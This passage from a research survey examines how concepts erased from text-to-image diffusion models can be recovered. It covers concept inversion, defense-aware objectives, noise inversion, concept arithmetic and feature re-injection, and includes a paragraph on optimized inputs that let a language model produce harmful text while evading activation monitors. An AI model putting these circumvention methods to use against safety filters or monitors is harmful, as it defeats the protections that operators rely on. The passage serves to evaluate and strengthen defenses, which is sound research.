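Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, adapted textual inversion, the technique that personalization tools use to learn new token embeddings. Their attack, concept inversion, adds a placeholder token to the vocabulary and trains its embedding v on images of the erased concept:

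minimize over v:  E ‖ε − ε*(z_t, v)‖².

Here z_t is an image's latent with noise ε added, and ε* is the erased model's noise estimate for a prompt containing the placeholder. UnlearnDiffAtk minimizes the same kind of error but has to replace each vector with the nearest real token, while v can take any value. The model's weights stay frozen, but the attacker needs access to them, as well as knowledge of the erasure method, some example images and a fairly powerful computer.

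Pham and colleagues attacked seven methods. Five edit the model's weights: ESD, UCE, Selective Amnesia, Forget-Me-Not and Ablating Concepts. The other two, Safe Latent Diffusion and negative prompting, act during generation. Negative prompting puts the concept's name where the guidance formula normally has an empty prompt.

For ten everyday objects, a classifier recognized the erased object in an average of 3.5% of images from the weight-edited models before the attack and about 50% after it. For the two generation-time methods, the share rose from about 26% to 78%, the same as for the undefended model. Across all seven methods, recognition of two erased celebrities rose from 8% to 67%.

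Pham and colleagues concluded that these methods work as input filters. The erased models respond differently to the concept's name and similar text, but can still draw the concept when another input describes it. An embedding learned on a model with Van Gogh's style erased also produced that style in the original model, which suggests that the embedding was another description of the same concept. Their claim that all seven methods "can be fully circumvented" is too strong, because recognition of churches and English springers erased with Forget-Me-Not was still 0% after the attack.

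A learned embedding might also introduce a concept the model had never learned. To test this, Pham and colleagues trained two small models on handwritten digits, leaving one digit out of the second model's training data. Textual inversion worked much worse for the missing digit. Clear recovery of an erased concept is therefore good evidence that the model had kept most of it.

### Putting the defense inside the attack

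Ordinary textual inversion failed against negative prompting and Safe Latent Diffusion. Its objective uses a single noise estimate, while both defenses act later, when the software combines several estimates, so the optimizer never had to overcome them. Pham and colleagues then built each defense into the objective. For negative prompting, they looked for an embedding v that comes as close as possible to satisfying

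ε(z, c) + s · (ε(z, v) − ε(z, c)) = ε(z) + s · (ε(z, c) − ε(z)),

where c is the concept's name and s the guidance scale. The left side is the defended estimate and the right side is the ordinary estimate for the concept. Rearranging gives

ε(z, v) − ε(z) = (2 − 1/s) · (ε(z, c) − ε(z)).

At a guidance scale of 7.5, the factor is 1.87, so the embedding has to shift the noise estimate almost twice as far toward the concept as the concept's name does. The defense then reduces this shift to normal strength.

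Safe Latent Diffusion was harder to attack because its correction at each step depends on the earlier steps. Pham and colleagues approximated the correction from a sample of those steps. The method's strongest setting resisted the attack best, but it could change the picture completely.

SAeUron, CASteer and Concept Steerers act inside the denoiser or the text encoder, so they change the single noise estimate itself. Ordinary concept inversion would therefore account for them automatically, as long as the attacker keeps the intervention on during training. If the intervention is off, the attacker would learn an ordinary embedding for the concept, which the defense might treat like any other description of it.

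### No published test on feature ablation or steering

No published work appears to have tested concept inversion on SAeUron, SAEmnesia, Concept Steerers or ActErase. Kim and Ghadiyaram report only attacks that produce text prompts, as does *ActErase*. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests six erasure methods by adding features to the models' activations, but mentions SAeUron and SAEmnesia only as related work.

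Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Co-occurring Associated Retained Concepts in Diffusion Unlearning*, compared their method, ReCARE, with eleven others, all of which edit weights. Their results for tench show how poorly a test with optimized prompts can predict the outcome of concept inversion:

| Method | ASR without attack | ASR under UnlearnDiffAtk | ASR under concept inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
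| No defense | 96.8% | 92.0% | 98.0% |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.0% | 2.0% | 95.2% |
| SalUn | 0.0% | 2.0% | 91.6% |
| EraseDiff | 0.2% | 10.0% | 87.0% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.6% |
| ReCARE | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |

EraseDiff's results are a reason for caution about SAeUron, because the two had nearly the same ASR for nudity under UnlearnDiffAtk. *TINA* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports lower ASRs for concept inversion on tench, 34% for EraseDiff and 58% for SalUn, but these are still far above those for optimized prompts.

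*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap for RECE, another weight-editing method. A classifier recognized the erased concept in 7.2% of images under UnlearnDiffAtk and 58.2% under textual inversion, averaged over ten objects and three styles. *SuMa* (2025) attributes the strength of textual inversion to its larger search space.

The larger space doesn't always make concept inversion more effective. Against SalUn on nudity, Xiang and colleagues report an attack success rate of 2.8% for concept inversion, compared with 13.4% for UnlearnDiffAtk. Against ESD on Van Gogh's style, the rates are 8% and 32%. The learned embedding mostly produced portraits of the painter instead of pictures in his style.

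STEREO and ReCARE probably resist concept inversion because they run textual inversion during erasure and remove what it finds. For STEREO, this also badly impaired the model's ability to generate people. After STEREO erased nudity, CLIP ranked "person" as the best label for only 11% of images from harmless prompts about people, down from 97% for the original model.

### Can an embedding cancel a steering vector?

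The form of an edit limits what any input can achieve against it. The argument here is reasoning, not an experimental result.

Suppose a steering method adds a fixed vector q to every activation, and the model draws the concept from activation x. An input that produces x − q at the steered layer then restores the concept, because (x − q) + q = x. In the earlier two-number example, the method subtracts 4 from the first number, so q = (−4, 0). An attacker who wants the concept activation (4, 3) has to reach (8, 3) before the edit. Stronger steering only changes which activation the attacker has to reach.

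A projection can't be undone in this way. It turns both (8, 3) and (400, 3) into (0, 3), so no input gets the concept's direction through that layer. But CASteer's usual setting of β = 2 is a reflection, which is reversible, so an input that reaches (−4, 3) comes out as (4, 3). The clipped version prevents this because it leaves (−4, 3) alone and makes every positive amount negative. Gaintseva and colleagues introduced clipping to protect unrelated content, but it should also make the method harder to attack.

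SAeUron's gate has a similar effect, since a selected feature can't exceed its threshold after the edit. ActErase overwrites its masked entries regardless of the input.

Whether an attacker can reach x − q in a real model has to be tested. Concept Steerers shifts activations at layer 10 of Stable Diffusion 1.4's text encoder, but a learned embedding enters before the first layer. Shortcut connections carry part of the embedding past each layer, so an attacker could start by adding −q to the embedding, then optimize it to correct for the layers in between.

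The attacker is unlikely to cancel the shift exactly, though. The encoder's output has 59,136 numbers (77 positions with 768 each), and a single embedding gives the attacker only 768 to adjust. In CLIP's text encoder, a token also affects only its own position and later ones, so the attacker can't offset a shift applied to the marker that opens every prompt. But partial cancellation is enough if the denoiser can still draw the concept. Learning several embeddings at once would also make the task easier.

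The evidence is mixed. Overshooting succeeded against negative prompting once the attacker included the defense in the objective. Ring-A-Bell also overshoots, but it is limited to real tokens and searches without the defense. Only about 7% of its images got past Concept Steerers.

An attacker may also bypass a projection by finding an embedding that expresses the concept in other directions. Saha, Anguluri and Gaur (2026) designed PARSE to address this in *To Erase, or Not to Erase*. PARSE applies projections to the cross-attention values, the vectors that carry information from the prompt into the denoiser. It then runs textual inversion on the edited model. If the new embedding's value vector has a large component outside both the directions already erased and those meant to be kept, PARSE erases that component's direction too.

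In an invented example, PARSE has erased (1, 0, 0) and protects (0, 1, 0), and textual inversion finds the vector (0.6, 0.48, 0.64). The first number no longer has any effect and PARSE won't change the second, so it adds (0, 0, 1) to the erased directions if 0.64 exceeds its threshold. PARSE does not block embeddings that can express the concept through the protected directions.

### Finding the starting noise for a picture

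An attacker can also avoid the text altogether by running the denoising process backwards from a picture of the erased concept. This works with a deterministic sampler such as DDIM, which always gives the same picture for the same starting noise and prompt. Each backward step has to satisfy

z_t = a_t z_{t−1} + b_t ε*(z_t, ∅),

where z_{t−1} is the cleaner latent the attacker already has, z_t is the noisier one to be found, a_t and b_t are known constants, and ∅ is the empty prompt. The unknown z_t appears on both sides. Standard inversion gets around this by using the noise estimate for z_{t−1} instead, but the resulting errors accumulate.

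Xiang and colleagues' attack, TINA, takes 25 optimization steps at each of the 50 denoising steps to make the two sides match. The erased model then generates a picture from the final latent, again with an empty prompt. Against ESD's erasure of tench, TINA had an ASR of 70%, or 46% with too few optimization steps. Standard inversion with the concept named in the prompt reached 30%.

Xiang and colleagues tested TINA on twelve erasure methods, all of which edit weights. The ASR for four of them on nudity shows how differently a method can respond to the three kinds of attack:

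| Method | UnlearnDiffAtk | Concept inversion | TINA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 76.05% | 74.65% | 82.39% |
| AdvUnlearn | 23.24% | 76.76% | 78.87% |
| SalUn | 13.38% | 2.82% | 71.13% |
| STEREO | 25.35% | 16.90% | 80.99% |

TINA's attack success rate ranged from 68% to 78% for tench and from 44% to 80% for Van Gogh's style. Weng and colleagues also recovered objects from noise found by standard inversion. Using an empty prompt and access to the erased model, they made the concept reappear in over 90% of images for erasure methods without adversarial training.

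These results are weaker evidence that the concept remains in the model than they seem. The attacker already has the picture and succeeds by reproducing it, and a Stable Diffusion latent has 16,384 numbers, enough to encode much of that picture. Xiang and colleagues report no control with a concept the model never learned, such as the missing digit Pham and colleagues used. However, TINA's failures suggest that the model does contribute something. When TINA failed against STEREO on Van Gogh's style, it recovered the painting's layout but not its brushwork.

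Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024), in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, examined a related worry, that the recovered noise might be too unusual ever to occur. They inverted pictures of six concepts on nine weight-editing methods, using captions as guidance. To compare the likelihood of the recovered noise with that for ordinary photographs, they measured how far each group was from true random noise and took the ratio of the two distances. A ratio of 1 means the erased pictures are no less plausible than the photographs. The highest ratio was 2.49, for ESD on parachutes, and many methods had ratios close to the undefended model's.

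But the likelihood of Gaussian noise depends only on its overall length:

−log p(z) = ‖z‖²/2 + constant.

By this measure, a latent with a faint outline of a church can therefore be exactly as likely as one without any pattern. The test shows that the recovered noise has a typical size, but not that a user drawing random seeds would ever find it.

### Keeping the intervention on during inversion

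Neither Xiang and colleagues nor Rusanovsky and colleagues tested an activation-level method, but we can infer some of what should happen. ItD edits the text encoder only when it detects the concept, and an empty prompt contains nothing to detect. The denoiser is then the original one, so TINA should work about as well as on an undefended model. Concept Steerers still adds its shift to an empty prompt, but the resulting encoding is the same at every step, so the attacker can run the inversion with it in place of the usual one.

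SAeUron, CASteer and ActErase keep editing activations inside the denoiser. If the attacker runs the inversion with these edits off, generation with them on will no longer follow the same path. If the attacker leaves them on, the inversion equation has to be solved for the edited denoiser, and a gate that opens abruptly can leave that equation without a solution. For example, the made-up equation z = 1 − 0.2h, where h is 1 (gate open) if z is above 0.9 and 0 (gate closed) otherwise, has no solution, because a closed gate gives z = 1, which would open it, and an open gate gives z = 0.8, which would close it. An optimizer could still find an approximate solution, which might be enough to bring the concept back.

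The closest experiment tests IRECE, a defense that Weng and colleagues add to weight-edited models. At one step during generation, IRECE uses cross-attention to find where the concept is forming and replaces that part of the latent with fresh noise. This reduced the concept's return by up to 40% in the hardest starting-noise test. However, the inversion they describe runs on the erased model without IRECE, so the result doesn't cover an attacker who plans for the defense.

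### Trying ordinary random noise

Trying random seeds requires no optimization or access to the model's internals. Komaei Koma and colleagues tried 20 new seeds on each nudity prompt that had produced no nudity with a fixed seed. Nudity appeared in 25% of the new images for UCE, 7% for ESD, 1% for SalUn and 31% for SAFREE, which edits the prompt's embeddings and related features during generation. They didn't test any method based on sparse autoencoders.

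New seeds add risk because an attacker can retry with them, even though they didn't make the defenses worse on average. SAFREE failed on 41% of images with the fixed seed and 36% with the 20 seeds.

Lu and colleagues instead added extra noise after every denoising step and kept whichever of several images best matched the erased concept. The classifier detected the concept in 27.7% of images from the version of ESD that edits layers outside cross-attention, compared with 16.6% under UnlearnDiffAtk. For STEREO, the figure was only 1.1%.

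### Combining several prompts

Concept arithmetic also works without optimization, but the attacker needs an interface that combines the guidance from several prompts in one picture. Some commercial services offer this. Petsiuk and Saenko (2024), in *Concept Arithmetics for Circumventing Concept Inhibition in Diffusion Models*, write g(c) for the change that prompt c makes to the noise estimate. If c is the erased concept and d an unrelated one, the attacker computes

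g(c with d) − g(d).

In an undefended model, the effects of two concepts roughly add up, so the difference is close to g(c). Petsiuk and Saenko argue that weight editing mainly changes the model's response near the concept's own name and affects distant combinations less. Suppose the concept contributes (4, 0), the unrelated one contributes (0, 3), and erasure weakens the combination by only 20%. The combination gives (3.2, 2.4), and subtracting (0, 3) leaves (3.2, −0.6), which recovers most of the concept's original (4, 0).

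They tested this and related combinations on ESD, UCE and Selective Amnesia for nudity, and on ESD, UCE and Ablating Concepts for objects and cartoon characters. The attacks brought back the concepts far more often than ordinary prompts did, though Ablating Concepts resisted them better after twice as much training.

Petsiuk and Saenko suggest that a defense has to change the model's output for all concepts, not just near the erased one. A constant shift does so and may still fail. If it changes the guidance for every prompt by the same amount δ, then

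(g(c with d) + δ) − (g(d) + δ) = g(c with d) − g(d),

and the defense disappears from the result. A real denoiser doesn't respond to the shift in exactly the same way for every prompt, so the cancellation would only be approximate. Projection and feature ablation should hold up better, because they remove the concept from the combined prompt and find little to remove from the unrelated one, so the subtraction doesn't bring it back.

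## Recovery through features the intervention left alone

Projection and feature ablation can withstand concept arithmetic only if they remove most of what the denoiser uses to draw the concept. If an ablation removes the features for a dog's ears but leaves those for its fur, an attacker could look for an input that activates the fur features enough to bring back the dog.

In an invented example, an activation has two numbers, 3 for ears and 4 for fur. A later layer measures how much "dog" the activation contains along the direction (0.8, 0.6):

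0.8 · 3 + 0.6 · 4 = 4.8.

Ablating the ear feature changes the activation to (0, 4), and the reading drops to 2.4. If the attacker finds an input that doubles the fur feature, the activation becomes (0, 8) and the reading returns to 4.8. The later layer then gets as strong a signal for "dog" as it did before the ablation, even though the ear feature is still zero.

A negative multiplier doesn't prevent this kind of recovery. Changing the ears feature from 3 to −3 lowers the reading to 0, and the attacker would have to triple the fur feature to 12 to get back to 4.8. But SAeUron edits a feature only where it is active, so an input that produces (0, 8) from the start avoids the edit.

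This recovery can work in a real generator only if the later layers can draw the concept from the remaining features and some input strengthens those features without also activating the ablated ones. Such an input may be hard to find, because ears and fur usually appear together and the denoiser has learned to draw them together.

### What complete erasure would require

The ablation in the example fails because it removes one feature rather than the direction the later layer reads. Projecting out that direction subtracts 4.8 × (0.8, 0.6) from (3, 4) and leaves (−0.84, 1.12), which the layer reads as zero. The layer would also read zero for any other input after the same projection. But another layer may read along a different direction, so an operator needs a condition that covers every layer that might read the activations.

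Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, give such a condition for linear readers, which compute a weighted sum of the activation's numbers. The average activation has to be the same with and without the concept:

E[x | concept] = E[x | no concept].

This holds exactly when no linear classifier can predict the concept better than one that ignores the activation.

Suppose the average activation is (3, 4) for dog pictures and (0, 1) for all others. Setting the first number to zero gives (0, 4) and (0, 1), so the fur still gives the dog away. LEACE instead changes each activation to

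r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ),

where μ is the overall average. The matrix W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, P projects onto the directions that still vary with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. If half the pictures show dogs and the rescaling changes nothing, both averages move to (1.5, 2.5). Belrose and colleagues prove that, among linear edits that meet the condition, this one changes the activations least on average.

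CASteer's steering vector is a difference of averages, so its projection with β = 1 meets LEACE's condition on the prompt pairs used to compute the vector. Its usual setting of β = 2 doesn't, because it reverses the difference between the averages, which a linear classifier can still detect. This doesn't make β = 2 worse at erasure, since a denoiser that draws Snoopy when the activation's component along the vector is high won't necessarily draw him when it is strongly negative. LEACE's condition tests whether a linear classifier can detect the concept, which is stricter than testing whether the denoiser can draw it.

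In another respect, the condition is too weak. Suppose a number is 2 in half of the dog pictures, −2 in the other half and 0 in all other pictures. Its average is zero with and without dogs, so it doesn't help a linear predictor detect them, but its square is 4 for dogs and 0 otherwise. The denoiser has many nonlinear operations, so its later layers could use such a signal. The averages also describe a particular set of inputs, and an optimized prompt or embedding may be nothing like those inputs.

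Complete linear erasure can also remove too much. In their work on ReCARE, Kim and colleagues collected words that CLIP associates with pictures of an erased concept, such as "person" for nudity, "freshwater" for tench and "stars" for Van Gogh. If an operator compares nude pictures with landscapes, their averages differ in every feature that represents people, and making them equal would erase people along with nudity. Comparing nude with clothed people avoids much of this damage, but it leaves in place the features that both kinds of picture share, which an attacker could try to use.

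### How widely SAeUron's concepts are spread

Several results suggest that SAeUron's selected features don't contain the whole concept. Cywiński and Deja classified objects from random features, using activations from the denoiser's pass without the prompt, so information about the object must have reached those features through the forming image and not directly from the text. But recognizing one of 20 objects is much easier than drawing it. A feature for water, for example, would help identify a fish but wouldn't give the denoiser enough information to draw one.

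SAeUron also exempts some features from ablation, however closely they match the concept. Before ranking the features, Cywiński and Deja exclude the 1% that activate most often, about 205 of the 20,480. This protects ordinary pictures, but it also leaves in place anything these features contribute to a picture of a dog.

The reconstruction error can carry more of the concept. It accounts for about 18% of the variance in SAeUron's object block, and its share may be larger for unusual prompts. Shi and colleagues trained autoencoders on the same block of Stable Diffusion 1.4 that explained 75% of the variance in held-out activations from the training pictures, but only 45% on new scenes. Their autoencoders were smaller and were trained on far fewer pictures than SAeUron's, so SAeUron's explained variance probably falls less on new scenes. The error could be mostly background texture or could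 include most of an ear, so its share of the variance is a poor measure of how much of the concept it contains.

Cats and dogs share a head feature early in denoising, so sparing it to protect cats also leaves part of a dog available. Later, the features selected for one animal respond weakly or not at all to the other. More features score highly early in denoising than late, so a concept seems to be spread across the most features while the picture's layout is still forming.

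For the styles missing from the autoencoder's training data, where SAeUron's UA was only 51%, Cywiński and Deja also report an in-domain retain accuracy of 67%, compared with 99% for the styles in the training data. The selected feature therefore missed much of the target style and also affected other styles. The same may happen with other concepts that the autoencoder's training data doesn't cover, but SAeUron normally uses an autoencoder trained on the target.

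Styles in the training data, by contrast, do not seem to depend heavily on shared features. Cywiński and Deja erased 49 of the 50 styles at once and reached a UA of 99.3%, while the classifier still recognized the remaining style in 96.7% of images. They repeated the test with three random choices of styles. If styles did depend heavily on shared features, erasing 49 of them should have badly damaged the fiftieth. An attacker may therefore have few other features to use to recover an erased style, which is consistent with SAeUron losing little accuracy when attacked on styles.

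Objects also spread across positions in the picture. In Cassano and colleagues' patch-replacement tests, adding a margin of one position raised UA from 49% to 85%, and a margin of two raised it to 89%. The features marked few positions early in generation, so an object's outline could form before the edit covered it. But leakage into neighboring patches doesn't show that the concept moves into other features at the same position.

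Two further results from Cassano and colleagues, both with guided sparse autoencoders (G-SAEs), are more relevant to other features. G-SAEs use concept labels during training to tie each concept to a feature. Subtracting the feature's direction wherever it detected the object gave a UA of 78%, while replacing the whole activation raised it to 94%. Some of the increase probably came from the margin around each replaced position. The rest suggests that the feature's direction didn't contain the whole object.

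On SDXL-Turbo, both edits used an autoencoder on a single block, and neither worked. Unlearning accuracy (UA) was 13.9% with steering and 14.4% with patch replacement, so the classifier still recognized the object in about 86% of images. Either the features failed to detect most of the object, or the model drew it using parts of the network outside the edited block.

### Feature splitting and absorption

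Sparse autoencoders can also split a concept across several features, leaving part of it outside the selected ones. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) described this feature splitting in a small language model, where a feature in a small autoencoder often became several more specific features in a larger one. In an image generator, a single "dog" feature might split into features for dogs' faces, running dogs and dogs seen from behind.

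Splitting a concept across several features is harmless if the operator finds all of them. But SAeUron's ranking can miss a feature that is active only in unusual pictures, such as dogs seen from behind, and an attacker could then look for a prompt that produces such pictures.

Absorption is harder to notice, because the main feature looks correct. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues found it in autoencoders trained on language models (*A is for Absorption*, 2024). One feature seemed to activate on words starting with "s", but it did not activate on "short". A feature specific to "short" activated instead, and its direction included the information about the first letter.

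Suppose the first number in an image generator's activation stands for "dog" and the second for "curly coat", and a poodle has the activation (4, 3). An autoencoder could represent it with two features, a dog feature of strength 4 and a curl feature of strength 3. It could also learn a single poodle feature with the direction (0.8, 0.6) and use it at strength 5, which gives the same (4, 3). Training favors the single feature if poodles are common enough, because it uses only one of the 32 features allowed at each position. The dog feature then stays at zero for poodles, so ablating it leaves the poodle unchanged.

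An ordinary prompt for a poodle would then get past the ablation without any attack. The published tests of SAeUron and its variants don't measure absorption, and the UnlearnCanvas prompts name only broad categories such as "dogs", so they would miss many cases. Testing a model after erasure on breeds, poses and unusual viewpoints would be an easy way to look for it.

### SAE-Audit: adding the missing features back

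SAE-Audit, which Shi and colleagues introduced in 2026, tests whether adding features to a model's activations brings back an erased concept. They applied it to six weight-editing methods: UCE, MACE, SPEED, SDErasure and two versions of ESD. One of those versions, ESD-u, changes only weights outside cross-attention, while the other five methods change only cross-attention weights. The 13 erased concepts are four objects, four painting styles, three copyrighted characters, a company logo and nudity.

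For each concept, they wrote 20 pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as "a photo of a cat on a busy city sidewalk" and the same sentence with a dog. They ran each pair with ten seeds. They kept a case only if the original model drew the concept for the prompt that named it but not for the other, and the erased model failed to draw it. Of the 78 combinations of concept and method, 67 had enough cases for the audit. In the other 11, the erasure failed too often on plain prompts.

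The audit then works in four steps:

1. It ranks 38 blocks of the U-Net by how strongly the original model responds to the concept, and selects the top three.
2. It trains a sparse autoencoder for each block on the original model's activations only, and uses it to compare the original and erased models.
3. It selects ten features per block that respond reliably to the concept in the original model and much less in the erased one.
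4. It adds those features' directions to the erased model's activations, at every position and every denoising step.

The score in the third step is

V = A(1 − R),

where A measures how consistently the feature responds to the concept in the original model, and R is the share of that response that survives erasure. In an invented case, a feature with A = 3 whose response falls from 2 to 0.2 has R = 0.1 and a score of 2.7. If its response falls only to 1.8, R is 0.9 and the score is 0.3.

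The added vector is the same for every test prompt and seed. Shi and colleagues chose its overall strength on one group of scenes and tested it on a different group. As a control, they added the same amounts along randomly chosen features. They counted a concept as recovered if the detector's scores were significantly higher than with the random features and the success rate was at least 20 percentage points higher.

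Shi and colleagues ranked the blocks in two ways, by how consistently they responded to the concept and by how large the response was relative to background activation. The audit recovered the concept in 22 of the 67 combinations with the first ranking and in 37 with the second. At least one ranking worked in 40 combinations, including 26 of the 28 involving objects or nudity. Counting a recovery with either ranking gives the audit two chances on the same test images, so 37 is a fairer result for a single procedure. They call all these results exploratory because earlier test results influenced some of their design choices.

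The next table gives the average success rate for several ways of choosing the added direction, both over all 67 combinations and for each kind of concept. All of them use the second ranking.

| Added direction | All | Objects | Styles | Characters and logo | Nudity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE-Audit's features | 40% | 68% | 24% | 17% | 66% |
| Features chosen by SAeUron's score | 35% | 62% | 22% | 20% | 21% |
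| Features with the largest response | 22% | 57% | 8% | 0% | 5% |
| Plain difference of averages | 20% | 20% | 37% | 4% | 18% |
| Another concept's features | 4% | 4% | 9% | 1% | 0% |
| Random features | 2% | 4% | 1% | 1% | 5% |

The choice of direction matters, since random pushes of the same size brought back the concept only 2% of the time, compared with 40% for the chosen directions. Some of the successes were only fragments or textures that triggered the detector, so the 40% overstates how often the complete concept returned.

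The plain difference of averages, which doesn't use an autoencoder, works better for styles than the selected features do. It restored the brushwork of Van Gogh, Monet and Kirchner, while the selected features recovered little besides Seurat's. A style may involve small changes to many features, and selecting ten per block would lose most of them. This doesn't necessarily conflict with SAeUron's success in erasing a style with one feature, because the two methods use different autoencoders and styles. Removing one necessary part of a style can also be enough to erase it, even if drawing it requires many parts.

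Adding the features only during the first 25 of the 50 denoising steps kept most of the effect, with an average success rate of 19%, compared with 24% when they were added at every step. Adding them only during the last 25 gave 9%. These averages come from 72 of the audits, mostly with the first ranking. The pattern reversed in most tests on Seurat, but overall it suggests that leaving the first steps unedited, as SAEmnesia allows, is riskier than leaving the last ones unedited.

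### The fresh test and the FLUX pilot

To get cleaner evidence, Shi and colleagues rebuilt the audit for cats erased with UCE and fixed every setting before generating new images. They used 48 combinations of prompt and seed from six new kinds of scene and kept all of them, including any the earlier filter would have dropped. The detector found cats in 7 of 48 images with the selected features and in none with random features or without an intervention. The gain of 14.6 percentage points is below their threshold for recovery. But the same strict detector found cats in only 21 of the original model's 48 images, so the intervention restored cats to about a third of the original rate.

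Three people then judged 20 cat images per condition. At least two of them recognized a cat in 12 images with the selected features, 2 with random features and 18 from the original model. At least two found both a recognizable cat and the requested scene in 10 images with the selected features and 1 with random features. These results show that whole cats can return, but they cover only one concept and one erasure method.

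On the same 48 cases, with pushes of equal size, features chosen by SAeUron's score produced cats in 21 images, compared with 8 for SAE-Audit's own features. SAeUron's score therefore finds features that strongly influence whether the denoiser draws a cat. This supports ablating those features, but doesn't show that the denoiser needs them to draw one.

A pilot test on FLUX.1 Schnell used one dog breed, the English springer, which had been erased with Double Projections, a weight-editing method. The detector found the breed in 11 of 48 images with the selected features, 8 with random features, 6 from the erased model without an intervention and 26 from the original model. The selected features also gave slightly but consistently higher average detector scores than random features. The difference of three images between selected and random features is too small to establish that this kind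 of recovery works on FLUX.

### What the audit means for feature ablation

SAE-Audit takes the concept's direction from the original model and adds it to the erased one, so the direction itself may supply what the erased model has lost. When Shi and colleagues added an early version of the cat direction to a model with cats erased and prompted it for dogs, the detector found cats in 29 of 40 images, compared with 3 for random features. The audit shows that the erased model can still generate cats when given a cat direction, but not that the model has kept the direction or that a user could activate it.

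Activation-level erasure leaves the network's weights unchanged, so we already know that the rest of the network can still respond to the concept. Anyone able to add a vector after SAeUron's edited block should be able to bring the concept back, and anyone with that access could also switch SAeUron off. We don't know whether a prompt, an embedding or starting noise can carry the concept past the edit. SAE-Audit doesn't test this, because it leaves the prompt unchanged and writes directly into the activations.

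One of its controls comes closer to the ears-and-fur example. Shi and colleagues also selected features that still responded to the concept after erasure, using the score AR in place of A(1 − R), and added more of them, which is like doubling the fur after the ears have gone. With the first ranking, the average success rate was 4%, compared with 22% for features that erasure had weakened and 2% for random features. The surviving features brought the concept back in 3 of 67 combinations: bicycles erased with SDErasure, and trucks and cats erased with SPEED.

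This is the best available evidence against easy recovery through surviving features, but it does not rule out such recovery. The prompt pairs compare cats with dogs, so a feature that both animals share, such as fur, hardly differs between them and would not be selected. The audit also adds a fixed mixture of features everywhere in the picture, while an attacker could optimize the mixture for one picture. Weight editing may also have changed how later layers respond to the surviving features, whereas SAeUron leaves those layers unchanged.

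In a side experiment, Shi and colleagues took a model from which UCE had erased cats, passed its activations through an autoencoder, and discarded the reconstruction error, without adding any features. Cats returned in 16% to 34% of images, depending on the autoencoder. The autoencoders had been trained only on the original model, so their reconstructions may have moved the activations back toward that model's normal patterns. The same procedure had no effect when UCE had erased Van Gogh's style instead. Still, an operator who adds a sparse autoencoder to a weight-edited model as a second defense should check that it doesn't weaken the first.

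### Whether anyone has demonstrated rerouting

No published attack on SAeUron or its variants appears to show directly that the model can generate an erased concept through features that were not ablated. The closest evidence comes from attacks on objects, where UnlearnDiffAtk sharply lowered SAeUron's UA with and without patch replacement. Use of other features could explain the drop, but so could classifier errors. Neither Cywiński and Deja nor Cassano and colleagues report which features were active in the images counted as successful attacks.

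A convincing demonstration of rerouting would start by attacking the model with the defense running and confirming that the concept returned. It would then compare feature strengths before and after the attack. If the attack works by rerouting, the ablated features should stay inactive while others become stronger. Also ablating those stronger features should make the concept disappear again, while ablating an equal number of random features should not. If the concept remained after the stronger features were ablated, it must have come through the reconstruction error or another part of the network.

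The closest published result comes from language models. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024) optimized inputs that made a model produce harmful text while its activations looked harmless to a monitor. Their attacks worked against several kinds of monitor, including some based on sparse autoencoders. Against simple classifiers trained on activations, they often cut the detection rate from 100% to zero, while about 90% of the attempts to get harmful text still succeeded. Those monitors detected harmful activity without ablating anything, but SAeUron's gate and patch replacement also depend on detection. An image generator may give an attacker less freedom than a language model does, and nobody seems to have tried this kind of attack on one that uses feature ablation.

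## What the robustness scores measure: removed concepts, broken images and blocked gradients

UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on only 1.40% of nudity prompts against SAeUron, the lowest rate so far for feature ablation. SAeUron may have removed what the denoiser needs to draw nudity, but the rate would also be low if SAeUron ruined the images, the detector missed nudity, or the attack missed adversarial prompts that would have worked. No published test of feature ablation seems to rule out all of these last three explanations.

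### Ruined pictures

Cassano and colleagues measured how often feature ablation damages a picture. They had Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that answers questions about images, label pictures generated with erasure applied as good or bad. A bad picture had a large gray, white or black patch that clashed with its surroundings, consisted mostly of one flat color, or showed a faint ghostly shape on a flat background. Abstract, noisy or heavily stylized pictures counted as good, so the test covers only obvious damage.

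| Autoencoder | Bad pictures with the usual edit | Bad pictures with patch replacement |
|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 57.0% | 16.3% |
| SAEmnesia | 49.8% | 15.5% |
| G-SAE | 43.1% | 22.5% |
| SDXL-Turbo autoencoder | 61.0% | 8.0% |

Without erasure, the rate was 2% for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 1% for SDXL-Turbo. The benefit of patch replacement varied by object. With SAeUron's features, patch replacement cut the rate for birds from 98.0% to 3.9%, but the rate for dogs fell only from 56.9% to 52.9%, and the rate for humans stayed at 31.4%.

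These rates affect how to interpret the unlearning accuracies (UA). SAeUron had a UA of 87.2% in the same study. If 57% of those pictures were bad, between 30% and 43% were both intact and free of the object. Patch replacement had a slightly lower UA of 85.4%, but between 69% and 84% of its pictures were both intact and free of the object. These ranges assume that both rates describe the same pictures.

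A damaged picture can still show the object. On SDXL-Turbo, 61% of the pictures were damaged and the classifier recognized the object in 86%, so at least 47% were both damaged and recognizable.

Large multipliers probably damage the images by pushing activations out of their normal range. With each method's median multiplier, about 28% of the numbers in SAeUron's and SAEmnesia's edited activations fell outside the original distribution. The activation vectors are usually around 100 long, but some edited ones reached 1,000, and 51.3% of SAeUron's and 44.7% of SAEmnesia's fell outside the normal distribution of lengths. For G-SAE the figure was 99.5%, yet it produced the fewest bad pictures of the four methods, so unusual lengths can signal damage but don't reliably measure it.

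Qwen2-VL also missed much of the damage. Cassano and colleagues asked 18 people to judge 150 of the pictures and took the majority verdict on each.

| Share of pictures judged bad | No erasure | SAEmnesia | SAEmnesia's features with patch replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.0% | 90.7% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-VL | 10.0% | 39.5% | 14.0% |

The two SAEmnesia percentages match 39 and 17 of 43 pictures, so the sample is small, but the gap is large. If people judged all of SAEmnesia's pictures the same way, about one in ten would count as intact.

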